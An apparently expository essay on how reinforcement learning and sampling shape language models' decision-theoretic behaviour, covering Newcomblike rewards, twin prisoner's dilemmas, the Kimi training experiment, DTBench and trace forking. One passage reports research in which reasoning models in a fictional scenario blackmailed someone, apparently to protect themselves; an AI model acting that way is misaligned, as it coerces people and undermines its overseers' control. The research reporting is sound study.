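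Even with a shared draw, a causal agent that thinks it might be the simulation can endorse always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem with the seed-holder. But the boxes for a dollar show that CDT with self-locating beliefs can depend on the draws being separate. With a shared draw, an evidential agent keeps its money in that problem, because buying a box is certain evidence that the box is empty. A shared seed also lets EDT cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma with a known p.

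## Does training shape the distribution or the samples?

When a run reasons about its copies, it takes its own probabilities as given, but those probabilities come from training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually put it through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores go to individual samples, but the adjustment changes the distribution, including the probabilities of answers the model has never produced.

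On most tasks, it makes no difference whether training shapes the distribution or the samples. If a model solves a sum in six runs out of ten, each run's score depends only on what the model wrote in that run, so making correct answers more likely raises the average. In a twin prisoner's dilemma or Newcomb's problem, a run's score can also depend on how likely the model was to act as it did. Making the higher-scoring runs more likely then changes the scores of all the runs, and can lower the average.

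### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows when the agent takes an action, and a rule for the reward. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* by letting both rules also depend on the agent's policy. The reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s becomes R(s, a, π), where π is the policy, given as the agent's probabilities for every action in every state.

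The extra input breaks the Bellman equation, which many learning methods rely on. Under that equation, the best policy is worth as much in each state as the best action available there. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10, the most any policy can, but an agent with that policy would earn 15 by taking both boxes once. A program that searches for the best action will therefore move away from the best policy.

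Bell and colleagues expect most real tasks to be only partly like this. Most of what a self-driving car meets on the road responds to what the car does, and only some of it responds to how such cars are known to drive. This is one reason they study how ordinary learning methods behave in these problems before designing new ones.

### Where value learners end up

The methods they study are value-based. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. An *ε-greedy* learner tries the others with a small probability ε. A softmax learner turns its estimates into probabilities with the softmax formula and lowers the temperature as it goes. (This temperature divides estimates of reward, so it isn't the setting an operator chooses for a language model.)

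Suppose a learner starts out one-boxing half the time in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing 10, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both averages fall, reaching 2 and 7 when the learner one-boxes 20% of the time. Two-boxing always averages 5 more, so the learner ends up taking both boxes every time. It then earns 5 a round, half of what it would earn by always one-boxing.

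Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, because otherwise its estimates would favor a different action and it would switch. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, so it's the only one such a learner can settle on. The result requires the learner to keep exploring. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early may always one-box, because it never collects the evidence that would make it switch.

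Some learners never converge to a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but an ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city. In experiments on the lopsided version, a softmax learner reliably reached the two-thirds mixture if its temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and one ratifiable policy, an even split. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges to any policy in this problem, where the rewards near the even split push the learner away from it.

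Bell and colleagues also describe rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that picks each move with the same probability as the learner, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock earns 0, since the opponent also plays rock, and no policy earns more. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is an even split, which averages −3, the lowest average of any policy. They conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners don't converge here, and in their simulations the learners kept cycling among the three moves.

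These results date from 2021 and don't cover the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use on language models. Those methods adjust the probabilities directly instead of choosing from estimates of each action's value. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work. They also pointed to learners that assign values to whole policies. Earlier research had shown that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

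In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares whole policies in this way. In its Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box up to $10. A predictor with accuracy α behaves as if it drew its forecast from the agent's policy a fraction 2α − 1 of the time and otherwise tossed a coin. Each percentage point the agent adds to its probability of one-boxing costs it a cent on average and adds 10 × (2α − 1) cents to the expected contents of the opaque box. One-boxing therefore earns more when α is above 0.55, and the agent always one-boxed above that point. But the programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that evaluating policies gives the right answer when the agent knows how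 the world responds to them, but not that an agent could find this out from rewards.

### Ninety per cent cooperation

A common way to train language models is *group-relative* scoring, known as GRPO. The trainer draws a group of runs on the same prompt and reinforces each run by the difference between its score and the group's average. The runs can also play the twin prisoner's dilemma, with each run scored by its average payoff against the others.

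Suppose the model cooperates 90% of the time and the group is large. A cooperator gets 1 from nine opponents in ten and −1 from the tenth, averaging 0.8. A defector gets 2 from nine and nothing from the tenth, averaging 1.8. The group's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9. Cooperators score 0.1 below the group's average and defectors score 0.9 above it, so training makes defection more likely.

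| Runs that cooperate | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |

A defector scores 1 more than a cooperator at every stage, and the average score falls each time training acts on that difference. If all the runs in a group act alike, they all get the average score, so training has no difference to act on. A model that almost always cooperates can therefore stay that way, like the value learner that stopped exploring.

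Subtracting the average doesn't cause the problem. At 90% cooperation, both acts have positive raw scores, so reinforcing by raw score would push both up. But their probabilities must sum to 1, and defection gets the harder push, so its probability rises on average. Raw scores only add noise. For instance, if every run in a group happened to cooperate, a raw-score update would raise cooperation for that one step.

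Readers of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the research note that uses this scoring, argued about whether falling reward means the algorithm is broken. One compared the algorithm to a text predictor whose errors grow as it trains. The reply was that the model does improve against a fixed opponent. Always defecting earns 1.8 against a player that stays at 90% cooperation, while the original policy earns 0.9. The trained model earns less only because its opponent has changed along with it.

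### The missing slope

A run's expected payoff in this game is 2q − p, where p is its own chance of cooperating and q is its twin's. The payoff has a slope of −1 in p and +2 in q, holding the other fixed. Training changes weights that both copies share, so p and q move together, and the policy's expected payoff has a slope of −1 + 2 = +1.

Standard policy-gradient training captures only the −1, because it credits each run's score to the text that run wrote and treats the twin's act as part of the environment. The twin's text may also be a training sample, but it is credited with the twin's own score, which also falls by 1 if the twin cooperates.

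Scoring each run on the sum of both copies' payoffs restores the missing part, and training then favours cooperation. At 90% cooperation, a cooperator's pair earns 1.9 on average (2 if the twin cooperates, 1 if it defects), and a defector's pair earns 0.9. Cooperating takes 1 from the run's own payoff and adds 2 to its twin's, so the signal is +1, which equals the slope of the policy's value. A reply under *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggests that AI companies probably reward teams of subagents (several model instances working on one task) in this way.

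Pooled scores can also train a model to randomise. If a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2, a model that cooperates with probability p averages 9p − 8p², which is highest at p = 9/16. At that probability, a pair's expected total is the same whether a given sample cooperates or defects, so pooled training stops at about 56% cooperation, with an average score of 2.5. Individual scores would still train the model to always defect, for an average of 0.

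### When policy-gradient training does improve the policy

Some people think policy-gradient methods already optimise at the level of the policy. One commenter on the Kimi note claimed that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, produces evidential decision theorists. Another gave Newcomb's problem as a counterexample. Let p be the model's probability of one-boxing, let x be 1 if a run one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes, and let the reward be 10p − x. All the runs in a group come from the same weights and share p, so two-boxing runs always earn 1 more than one-boxing runs, and the update lowers p.

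The first commenter replied that this was still EDT, but with the tickle defence, because neither act is evidence about p if p is already fixed when the trainer compares two runs. The two eventually agreed that a model trained on the game's own payoffs will two-box, and disagreed mainly about what to call that.

The claim is correct if the environment responds to the sampled action. Against a predictor that knows the random seed, one-boxing runs always earn more than two-boxing runs, so ordinary training leads to one-boxing. Twins that share a seed also learn to cooperate. In these cases the reward depends only on the sampled action, and scoring samples is the same as improving the policy.

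It is also correct if the trainer adds the missing term to the gradient. Research on "performative" reinforcement learning, where the environment reacts to the policy, derives such a term, but calculating it requires knowing how the environment reacts. Trainers rarely know how human drivers will react, but they do know how a twin will, because it is the same model.

A third method, *evolution strategies*, makes small random changes to a model's weights, scores each altered version instead of each act, and moves the weights towards the versions that did well. If the model's twin gets the same changes, versions that cooperate more earn more, so the method leads to cooperation. If the twin has different weights, the slope goes back to −1.

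Altering the weights can matter even if the trainer still credits individual acts. When the versions in a group have different probabilities p of one-boxing, a run that one-boxes probably came from a version with a higher p, which the predictor treats better. The trainer is then in the same position as an evidential agent that doesn't know its own p. The rule from the twin prisoner's dilemma applies here too. With a reward of 10p − x, one-boxing runs score higher on average only if the variance of p across the group, divided by m(1 − m), exceeds one tenth, where m is the average p. If half the versions one-box 30% of the time and half 70%, the ratio is 0.16, and one-boxing runs average 4.8 while two-boxing runs average 4.2. If the versions are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the ratio is about 0.05 and two-boxing runs score higher.

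The grader can also change the result. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that maximises its score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. He finds that the agent's choices depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box. An evidential overseer would expect a one-boxer to have found the million and score it highly, while a causal overseer would score two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. Training on either overseer's scores would favour the act that overseer's theory prefers, whatever was in the box.

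### Training Kimi to defect

The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used individual scores and separate draws, the conditions under which theory predicts defection. It tested whether learning to defect would also change what the model says about decision theory. The researchers trained a rank-32 adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of Kimi K2.6. At each step, Kimi answered each of 32 prompts 16 times, and each answer received its average payoff against the other 15. Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers.

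Averaging over all the possible opponents in the group keeps the result from depending on which runs happen to be paired. In a group of four with two cooperators and two defectors, actual pairings might put the cooperators together and the defectors together, and the cooperators would come out ahead. In the games where a lone defector gets 2, a defector's lead in a group of 16 is 17/15 rather than 1, because no run plays itself.

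The prompts never used words like "prisoner", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. Some prompts were stories about rival traders or racing drivers. Others hid the choice in an unrelated task, such as writing a haiku that scored as cooperation if it mentioned a river. Half of the 32 games gave a lone defector a reward of 10. In those games, always cooperating isn't the best policy, and a model that started near full cooperation would have gained from defecting more often until its cooperation rate fell to 56%. Average reward still fell over the whole of training.

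In the stallholder game, Kimi at first held its prices. After 70 training steps, it still noted that the other stallholder would reason identically, but now concluded that both would slash their prices. It considered whether its choice could influence the other's, and dismissed the idea because the two choose at the same time.

The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also asked it the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a 2024 decision theory benchmark whose answers can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. On 24 questions, Kimi switched from an answer that agreed only with EDT to one that agreed only with CDT, and on 2 it switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the change went well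 beyond the kind of game Kimi had played.

The benchmark result counts one sampled answer per question, and Kimi's answers to some questions varied even before training. When the researchers asked one such question about a thousand times before training and again after, the share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%. With one answer drawn from each version, the answer to this question would change from EDT to CDT about 22% of the time and from CDT to EDT about 9% of the time. A single flip is therefore weak evidence that Kimi's most likely answer has changed, although sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce 24 flips in one direction and 2 in the other.

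Wording affected the result too. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi said yes in none of 20 runs before training and 18 of 20 after. When asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that problem, it said yes in none of 20 runs both before and after training.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a simplified setting to make it as easy as possible to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training might push models towards CDT more weakly and with more noise, though there could be far more of that training. Other training might easily override the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect is in commercial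 models.

As a countermeasure, they also propose teaching a model to choose the policy it would selfishly want every instance in its position to follow, and then to follow it. In the games where a lone defector's payoff is 2, the model would always cooperate, so training would have no defecting runs to reinforce. But an adversary could raise that payoff to 4, which makes the best policy to cooperate 75% of the time. If the model can't reliably produce those odds, training will favour runs in which it rationalises defecting, until it defects in every run. The researchers would rather give the model a random-number tool than teach it to randomise internally, which they consider dangerous.

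### Would reward-seeking models become causal decision theorists?

Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that this kind of generalisation is likely in models that seek reward. As the Kimi note and its readers report the argument, reinforcement learning favours behaving as CDT recommends, and a model that aims at reward in the current episode will probably behave that way. In the twin game, a reward-seeker that cooperates because its choice is evidence about its copy's choice scores lower than one that considers only what its own choice will cause. If training repeats that comparison often enough, it reinforces the second way of choosing, and a model might apply it elsewhere.

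This requires samples to be scored individually and drawn mostly separately. It also requires the model to learn a general way of choosing rather than a narrower rule, such as "defect in games like this". The Kimi experiment supports that last assumption for one model and one kind of training. A reader who accepted Mallen's account of behaviour said they wouldn't have expected the training to change the theory a model endorses.

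The main objection comes from results on current frontier models. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 runs. More capable models also tend to be less sympathetic to CDT on DTBench. The reader who raised this objection suggested that either training doesn't yet push frontier models towards causal behaviour, or the effect on stated views doesn't carry over to them, and they act on one theory while professing another. Someone who helped develop DTBench preferred the first explanation, and took the results as evidence that companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. A benchmark of what models choose, rather than what they endorse, would help to decide between the two explanations.

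Another reader expected commercial pressure to prevent the problem, because companies need their agents to work well together. A causal decision theorist could agree, since a developer's choice of training method causes the behaviour of every copy, so even on CDT the developer should train copies to cooperate with one another. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether this would produce models that accept evidential reasoning in general, or only models that cooperate where their developer benefits.

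Selection also happens between models. Within one model's training, runs that defect are favoured over runs that cooperate. But if several companies' models each play against their own copies, those that cooperate most will earn the highest average scores, and people may adopt them more widely. This selection compares whole policies, so it should favour cooperation. The reader who suggested it asked whether there are theoretical reasons to expect one pressure to be stronger than the other.

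## What does it show when a model answers both ways?

Researchers who want to know what training has done to a model usually ask it the same question many times and count the answers. If a model plays the twin prisoner's dilemma in 100 separate runs and cooperates in 70 of them, its probability of cooperating is somewhere near 0.7, but a model could arrive at that number in at least three ways.

A model that cooperates seven times in ten might be playing a mixed strategy, with those odds chosen to suit the game. It might favour cooperation but sometimes defect because of noise in its output. Or it might reason its way to cooperation in most runs and to defection in the rest, and be nearly certain of its answer each time.

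### Odds, slips and arguments

A mixed strategy should change with the game's payoffs. A model that chose its odds to suit the twin prisoner's dilemma would always cooperate when a lone defector gets 2 points, and would cooperate about 56% of the time when a lone defector gets 10. A model that cooperates 70% of the time in both versions isn't using a good strategy for either.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a theory of noisy choice in which each option has a strength, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. Softmax sampling is Luce's rule with exp(z/T) as the strength, where z is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Every sampled token therefore follows the rule by construction, whatever the strengths reflect.

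The *quantal response* model, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1995, ties the strengths to payoffs, so that players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. In its usual form, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another is proportional to the difference in their expected payoffs. A 70/30 split means odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying every payoff by ten would raise those odds to the tenth power, and the language model would defect only about once in 4,800 runs.

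The game theorist Reinhard Selten described a different kind of noise in 1975, the *trembling hand*, in which a player intends one action but occasionally takes another by mistake. Selten asked which equilibria remain as the probability of these mistakes approaches zero, so his idea fits a 99/1 split better than a 70/30 one. The mistakes in his model also need not become rarer when the stakes rise.

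If a model follows different arguments in different runs, the split between its answers need not depend on the stakes or the best odds. Each answer depends on the text the model writes first, so the reasoning trace is the place to look for why the answers differ.

### How much the trace settles

Write P(r) for the probability that the model writes the trace r, and q(r) for the probability that it cooperates once it has written r. Then

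P(cooperate) = Σ P(r) × q(r)

where the sum runs over every possible trace. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use a sum of this kind for a model's chance of each final answer, and estimate it from samples.

Suppose 70% of Model A's traces end with a 0.99 chance of cooperating and the other 30% end with a 0.01 chance, while every Model B trace ends with a 0.7 chance. Model A cooperates with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, so counting answers wouldn't distinguish the two models without a very large sample.

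Now count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If p is the overall probability of cooperating, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p), and it divides exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of q(r) across traces + average of q(r)(1 − q(r))

The variance of q(r) measures how much the answer depends on which trace the model writes. The average of q(r)(1 − q(r)) measures how much uncertainty remains once the trace is written. For Model A, the first is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.98² = 0.2017 and the second is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the choice of trace accounts for about 95% of the total variance.

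| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating | 0.696 | 0.7 |
| Share of the variance that the trace settles | 95% | 0% |
| Two answers drawn after the same trace agree | 98% | 58% |
| Two answers from separate runs agree | 58% | 58% |

This is the same division that showed how much a run's answer reveals about its copy, except that it uses traces instead of the possible values of p.

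The row on answers drawn after the same trace can be tested with little compute by stopping the model at the end of its trace, drawing an answer, then returning to the same point and drawing another. With twenty traces, Model A's two answers would agree for all or nearly all of them, and Model B's for about twelve. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes drawing several answers from each of several traces to get more varied answers.

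If "the sample" means the token that states the answer, the claim that the sample decides is true of Model B but nearly false of Model A, whose answer is 99% settled before that token is drawn. If it means the whole run, the claim is true of both models, but only Model A's reasoning affects the answer. Model B would still cooperate 70% of the time after a long argument for defection. Model A's trace comes close to a decision in Jeffrey's sense, because it picks out an act that then follows 99% of the time.

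For a Newcomb predictor or a copy with its own seed, the difference between the models hardly matters. A predictor that runs either model once will see it cooperate about 70% of the time, and two separate runs of either model agree 58% of the time. It matters more to someone who reads the trace before the answer appears, such as a developer monitoring an agent, who could predict Model A's answer with 99% accuracy but Model B's with only 70%.

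### Where in the trace the answer is fixed

When a trace ends with "so I will cooperate", that text almost determines the final token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues note that, in language models generally, the last few tokens are nearly deterministic given the text before them. Most models that reason before answering will therefore resemble Model A at the end of the trace, so it is more informative to ask how early the answer was fixed.

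The method starts from one complete response. At each token, it considers every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, draws 30 continuations from each, and records the final answers. The resulting curve shows the odds of each answer as the text grows.

They applied this in 2024 to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old. Answering one question required knowing which American actress was born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, when the model named Mia Sara instead and the probability shifted sharply to the wrong answer. The answer it finally gave had a probability of about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

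Sudden shifts of this kind occurred in 27% of the school mathematics questions, 43% of the questions from a broad knowledge exam, and none of the questions in a simple task about the state of a coin. Some shifts occurred at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket.

With only 30 continuations per token, though, the curves jump around so much that it is hard to tell a real fork from sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew up to 1,000 continuations at every token. Most of the jumps disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the draws are independent. They tested only two small models, on multiple-choice questions with fairly short answers.

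If a trace contains one fork and is otherwise stable, the seed affects the decision through a single draw, perhaps hundreds of tokens before the answer. Some answers form more gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. They picked traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, cut them off after each sentence, and added each partial trace to the same question without the hint. Across a hundred continuations from each point, the hinted answer usually became more likely by degrees, with no single sentence responsible.

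They also found that the reasons given in a trace don't always affect the answer. In a fictional scenario, four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed someone, apparently to protect themselves. The researchers took 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

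This complicates the third explanation of a 70/30 split, because two traces may contain opposite arguments and end in opposite answers without the arguments having caused the difference.

Résumé screening gives better evidence that a split between answers can be more than random variation around one preference. Macar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, because its decisions varied. On the eight prompts they selected, it recommended an interview 46% of the time on average. They generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of each résumé and grouped similar sentences. Sentences of the same kind shifted the odds in the same direction across many traces. Calling the candidate overqualified, for example, made the model less likely to recommend an interview.

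Kimi K2.6 shows a similar pattern on the decision theory question that it answered with CDT in 11.8% of runs (118 of 997) before its training in twin games. The question mentions LessWrong users' fondness for one-boxing. Another model compared how the traces described LessWrong, without knowing which answer each trace led to, and found that the traces ending in CDT were more hostile. Just over half of those traces contained at least one openly hostile term for the forum. This is only a correlation, since Kimi might have disparaged LessWrong because it was already heading for CDT. Resampling from the sentence before the insult would help to show which came first.

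### Nine models and a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports an experiment that comes close to separating the three explanations. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They ran each model ten times at each score, at temperature 1 and with low reasoning effort where they could set it.

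The models gave a percentage for each action rather than choosing one, and the prompt explained that the action would be drawn at random from those percentages. A mixed strategy would therefore appear in the text of a single run. A model that outputs 70/30 in all ten runs gives a mixed strategy each time. If it outputs 100/0 in seven runs and 0/100 in three, the average is still 70/30, but no run contains a mixed strategy.

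An average of 70/30 over ten runs would have a standard error of zero if the model stated 70/30 every time, and about 15 points if it stated 100/0 seven times and 0/100 three times. In a version of the game with larger payoffs, most of the intermediate averages had standard errors of 15 to 17 points. The largest possible standard error for ten percentages is about 17 points, which requires half to be 0% and half to be 100%. So in most of these cases the model was nearly certain in each run, but not always of the same answer.

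Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time. GPT-4o randomised at every score, and its cooperation rate rose only slowly as the score increased. Six newer models never cooperated at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher scores.

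Two of Haiku's traces at a score of 80% reach opposite answers to the same prompt. In one, Haiku reasons like a causal decision theorist. It notes that both players are rational and have the same dominant action, and concludes that both will defect. In the other, it reasons like an evidential decision theorist and takes the score as the chance that the other player does the same as it does. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperates.

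In that second calculation, cooperation is the better act above 75%, which is Lewis's threshold for these payoffs. In other traces, the model assumes that a player who doesn't copy its choice will defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Kimi K2.6, given a score of exactly 50%, calculated that the two acts were equally good. It cooperated with certainty in one run and defected with certainty in another, although a tie is the only case in which randomising doesn't lower the expected payoff.

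Some evidence also points to noise. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, it moved gradually from defection to cooperation over a range of scores. At high effort, it switched abruptly around 50%, so more reasoning removed most of the intermediate rates. But multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 made no qualitative difference to any model's behaviour, whereas quantal response predicts much sharper switches at higher stakes. Quantal response could still fit this result if the models judge payoffs relative to one another, because scaling them all would then change nothing.

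The models did randomise in Chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time, and most of the models began with those odds when they had no similarity score. The prisoner's dilemma gives no comparable reason to choose 70/30. If a model states 90/10 in Chicken but switches between extremes in the prisoner's dilemma, it is probably playing a mixed strategy in Chicken and following different arguments in the prisoner's dilemma.

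The researchers' first prompt told the model only that it was some percentage "similar" to its opponent. They dropped this prompt because the models understood the word in incompatible ways. In some traces it meant a general likeness in style or values. In others it meant the chance that the two answers were correlated, or the chance that both players were sampling from the same distribution. The last two differ because one concerns the individual answers and the other concerns the distribution, and two players can draw independently from the same distribution.

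### What ten runs can establish

If a model cooperates with probability 0.7, the standard error of its cooperation rate over n all-or-nothing answers is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n), or about 0.14 for ten answers. Someone who sees seven cooperations in ten answers can say with 95% confidence only that the true probability is between about 0.35 and 0.93. A model that cooperates with probability 0.5 will cooperate in seven or more of ten answers about 17% of the time.

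The height of Haiku's peak is very uncertain, but its fall to zero isn't. If the probability had stayed at 0.7 for the next score, the chance of ten defections in a row would have been about six in a million.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The error is about 0.05 with a hundred runs and about 0.014 with a thousand. Kimi chose CDT in 118 of 997 answers, which puts its probability of choosing CDT within about two points of 12%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 of its runs. Either model might still answer otherwise, but probably in no more than 3% of runs.

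Running the same prompt more times doesn't show how a model would respond to a different prompt. When the similarity experiment gave the same information but described the players as some percentage "different" rather than similar, Haiku defected at every score, so its 70% figure was specific to the original wording as well as to that model.

A survey that asks each model once can show very little. Two copies of the 70/30 model will give opposite answers 42% of the time, and a reader who saw only those answers would conclude that the models disagreed. Unanimous answers are better evidence but still not strong. Informal surveys posted online have put Newcomb's problem to several chatbots and reported that all of them took one box. If seven models each answer once and all one-box, each could still have only a 0.65 probability of one-boxing, since seven such models would all one-box about one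 time in twenty.

### A benchmark for decision theory

DTBench, which Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published in 2024, uses many questions rather than one. It includes the attitude questions that the researchers put to Kimi, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy that moves second without seeing your choice. It also has capability questions, which have right answers. In one of these, Alice is about to face the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and the model has to say whether she should wear a sleep mask.

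Developers have begun to use the benchmark. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests and risks, found, as the benchmark's creators had, that more capable models lean more towards EDT.

Cooper reviewed Opus 4.7's answers in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about the system card. Leaving aside a group of questions she considers confounded, the model didn't fully agree with EDT on 17 questions. EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory all recommend the same answer on 13 of these, so a preference for one of the other two theories can't explain why the model departed from EDT there. On one of the 13, which resembles the smoking problem, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although EDT with the tickle defence and functional decision theory both recommend smoking.

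The confounded questions account for another 16 answers that weren't fully evidential. In one, an assistant notices that a training program will make an AI agent behave more like a causal decision theorist, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who doesn't accept CDT could also give it if they don't think a warning is obligatory. Cooper thinks the published graph probably includes these questions, which would make the model look less evidential than it is.

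Four runs that agree don't establish much about a single question. A model that answers "No" with probability 0.47 will give that answer four times in a row about one time in twenty. Averaging over a hundred or more questions makes the overall score much steadier, but the score has the same ambiguity as the 70/30 split. A model with an EDT score of 70% might always give the EDT answer on 70% of the questions and never on the rest, or it might give the EDT answer 70% of the time on every question. Repeating each question and comparing the answers would distinguish these cases, just as drawing two answers after each trace distinguishes Model A from Model B.

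### Can a model know or control its own odds?

Suppose a run correctly concludes that it should cooperate with probability 0.7. If it then answers immediately, its logits need not match that conclusion, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

It could instead write down a whole number from 1 to 10 and cooperate if the number is 7 or less. This uses the sampler, but works only if the model writes each number equally often. If it wrote 7 in 40% of runs and spread the rest evenly over the other nine numbers, it would cooperate 80% of the time. The model might also not follow the number, since it can still reason its way to cooperating after writing 9 or to defecting after writing 3.

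In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) found that when models sample from a range of options, the samples shift from what is statistically normal towards what the model treats as ideal. This happened in fields as different as public health and economic trends. They didn't ask models to hit a requested probability, but if the same shift occurs in a choice between cooperating and defecting, a model that aims for a 70/30 split will overshoot towards whichever act it regards as better.

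It is no easier for a single run to know the model's odds of giving each answer than to produce answers at those odds. A run has only its own trace in its context, and by the end the trace has usually made one answer nearly certain. If a run of Model A estimated the model's probability of giving a particular answer from how convinced it was, it would report 99% or 1%, when the correct figure is 70%. To estimate this accurately, it would need records of other runs or some knowledge about itself from training.

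One part of the similarity study tested such knowledge indirectly. The researchers showed a judge model another model's answers and reasoning on benchmark questions and asked how similar the two models were. The judge didn't see its own answers, so it had to rely on what it thought it would have said. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the actual answers rarely matched, but the judges rated the models' similarity above 60%.

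The mistake made the models more cooperative. When they then played the prisoner's dilemma with scores based on their actual exam answers, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. With the scores they had estimated for themselves, they averaged 1.62 points.

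## What does the temperature setting do to the model's decision?

A run of a language model can't reliably set its own odds of cooperating, but whoever runs the model can often change them by adjusting the temperature. When the answer is a single token, lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely answer, and no positive temperature changes which answer that is. Both patterns can fail when the model writes a reasoning trace before answering.

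### Temperature acts on tokens

The program divides the logits by the temperature T before it draws each token, and each token drawn affects the next logits. It applies the temperature directly to the choice between "cooperate" and "defect" only when those are the tokens it is choosing between.

Suppose a trace passes three points where it can go one of two ways. The model takes the favoured way with probability 0.8 each time, and cooperates only if it does so all three times. At T = 1 it cooperates in 0.8³, or 51%, of runs. Halving the temperature to T = 0.5 raises each 0.8 to 0.94, so the model cooperates in 83% of runs. Applying the two-action formula to the overall 51% would give only 52%. At T = 1.5 the model cooperates in 37% of runs, while the formula would give 51%.

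Temperature can even move the odds in the opposite direction from the formula. Suppose the trace opens with one of three tokens. The first has probability 0.40 and always leads to cooperation, while the other two have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 and always lead to defection. The model defects in 60% of runs at T = 1, but it cooperates every time under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

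| Temperature | Model cooperates | Two-action formula, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

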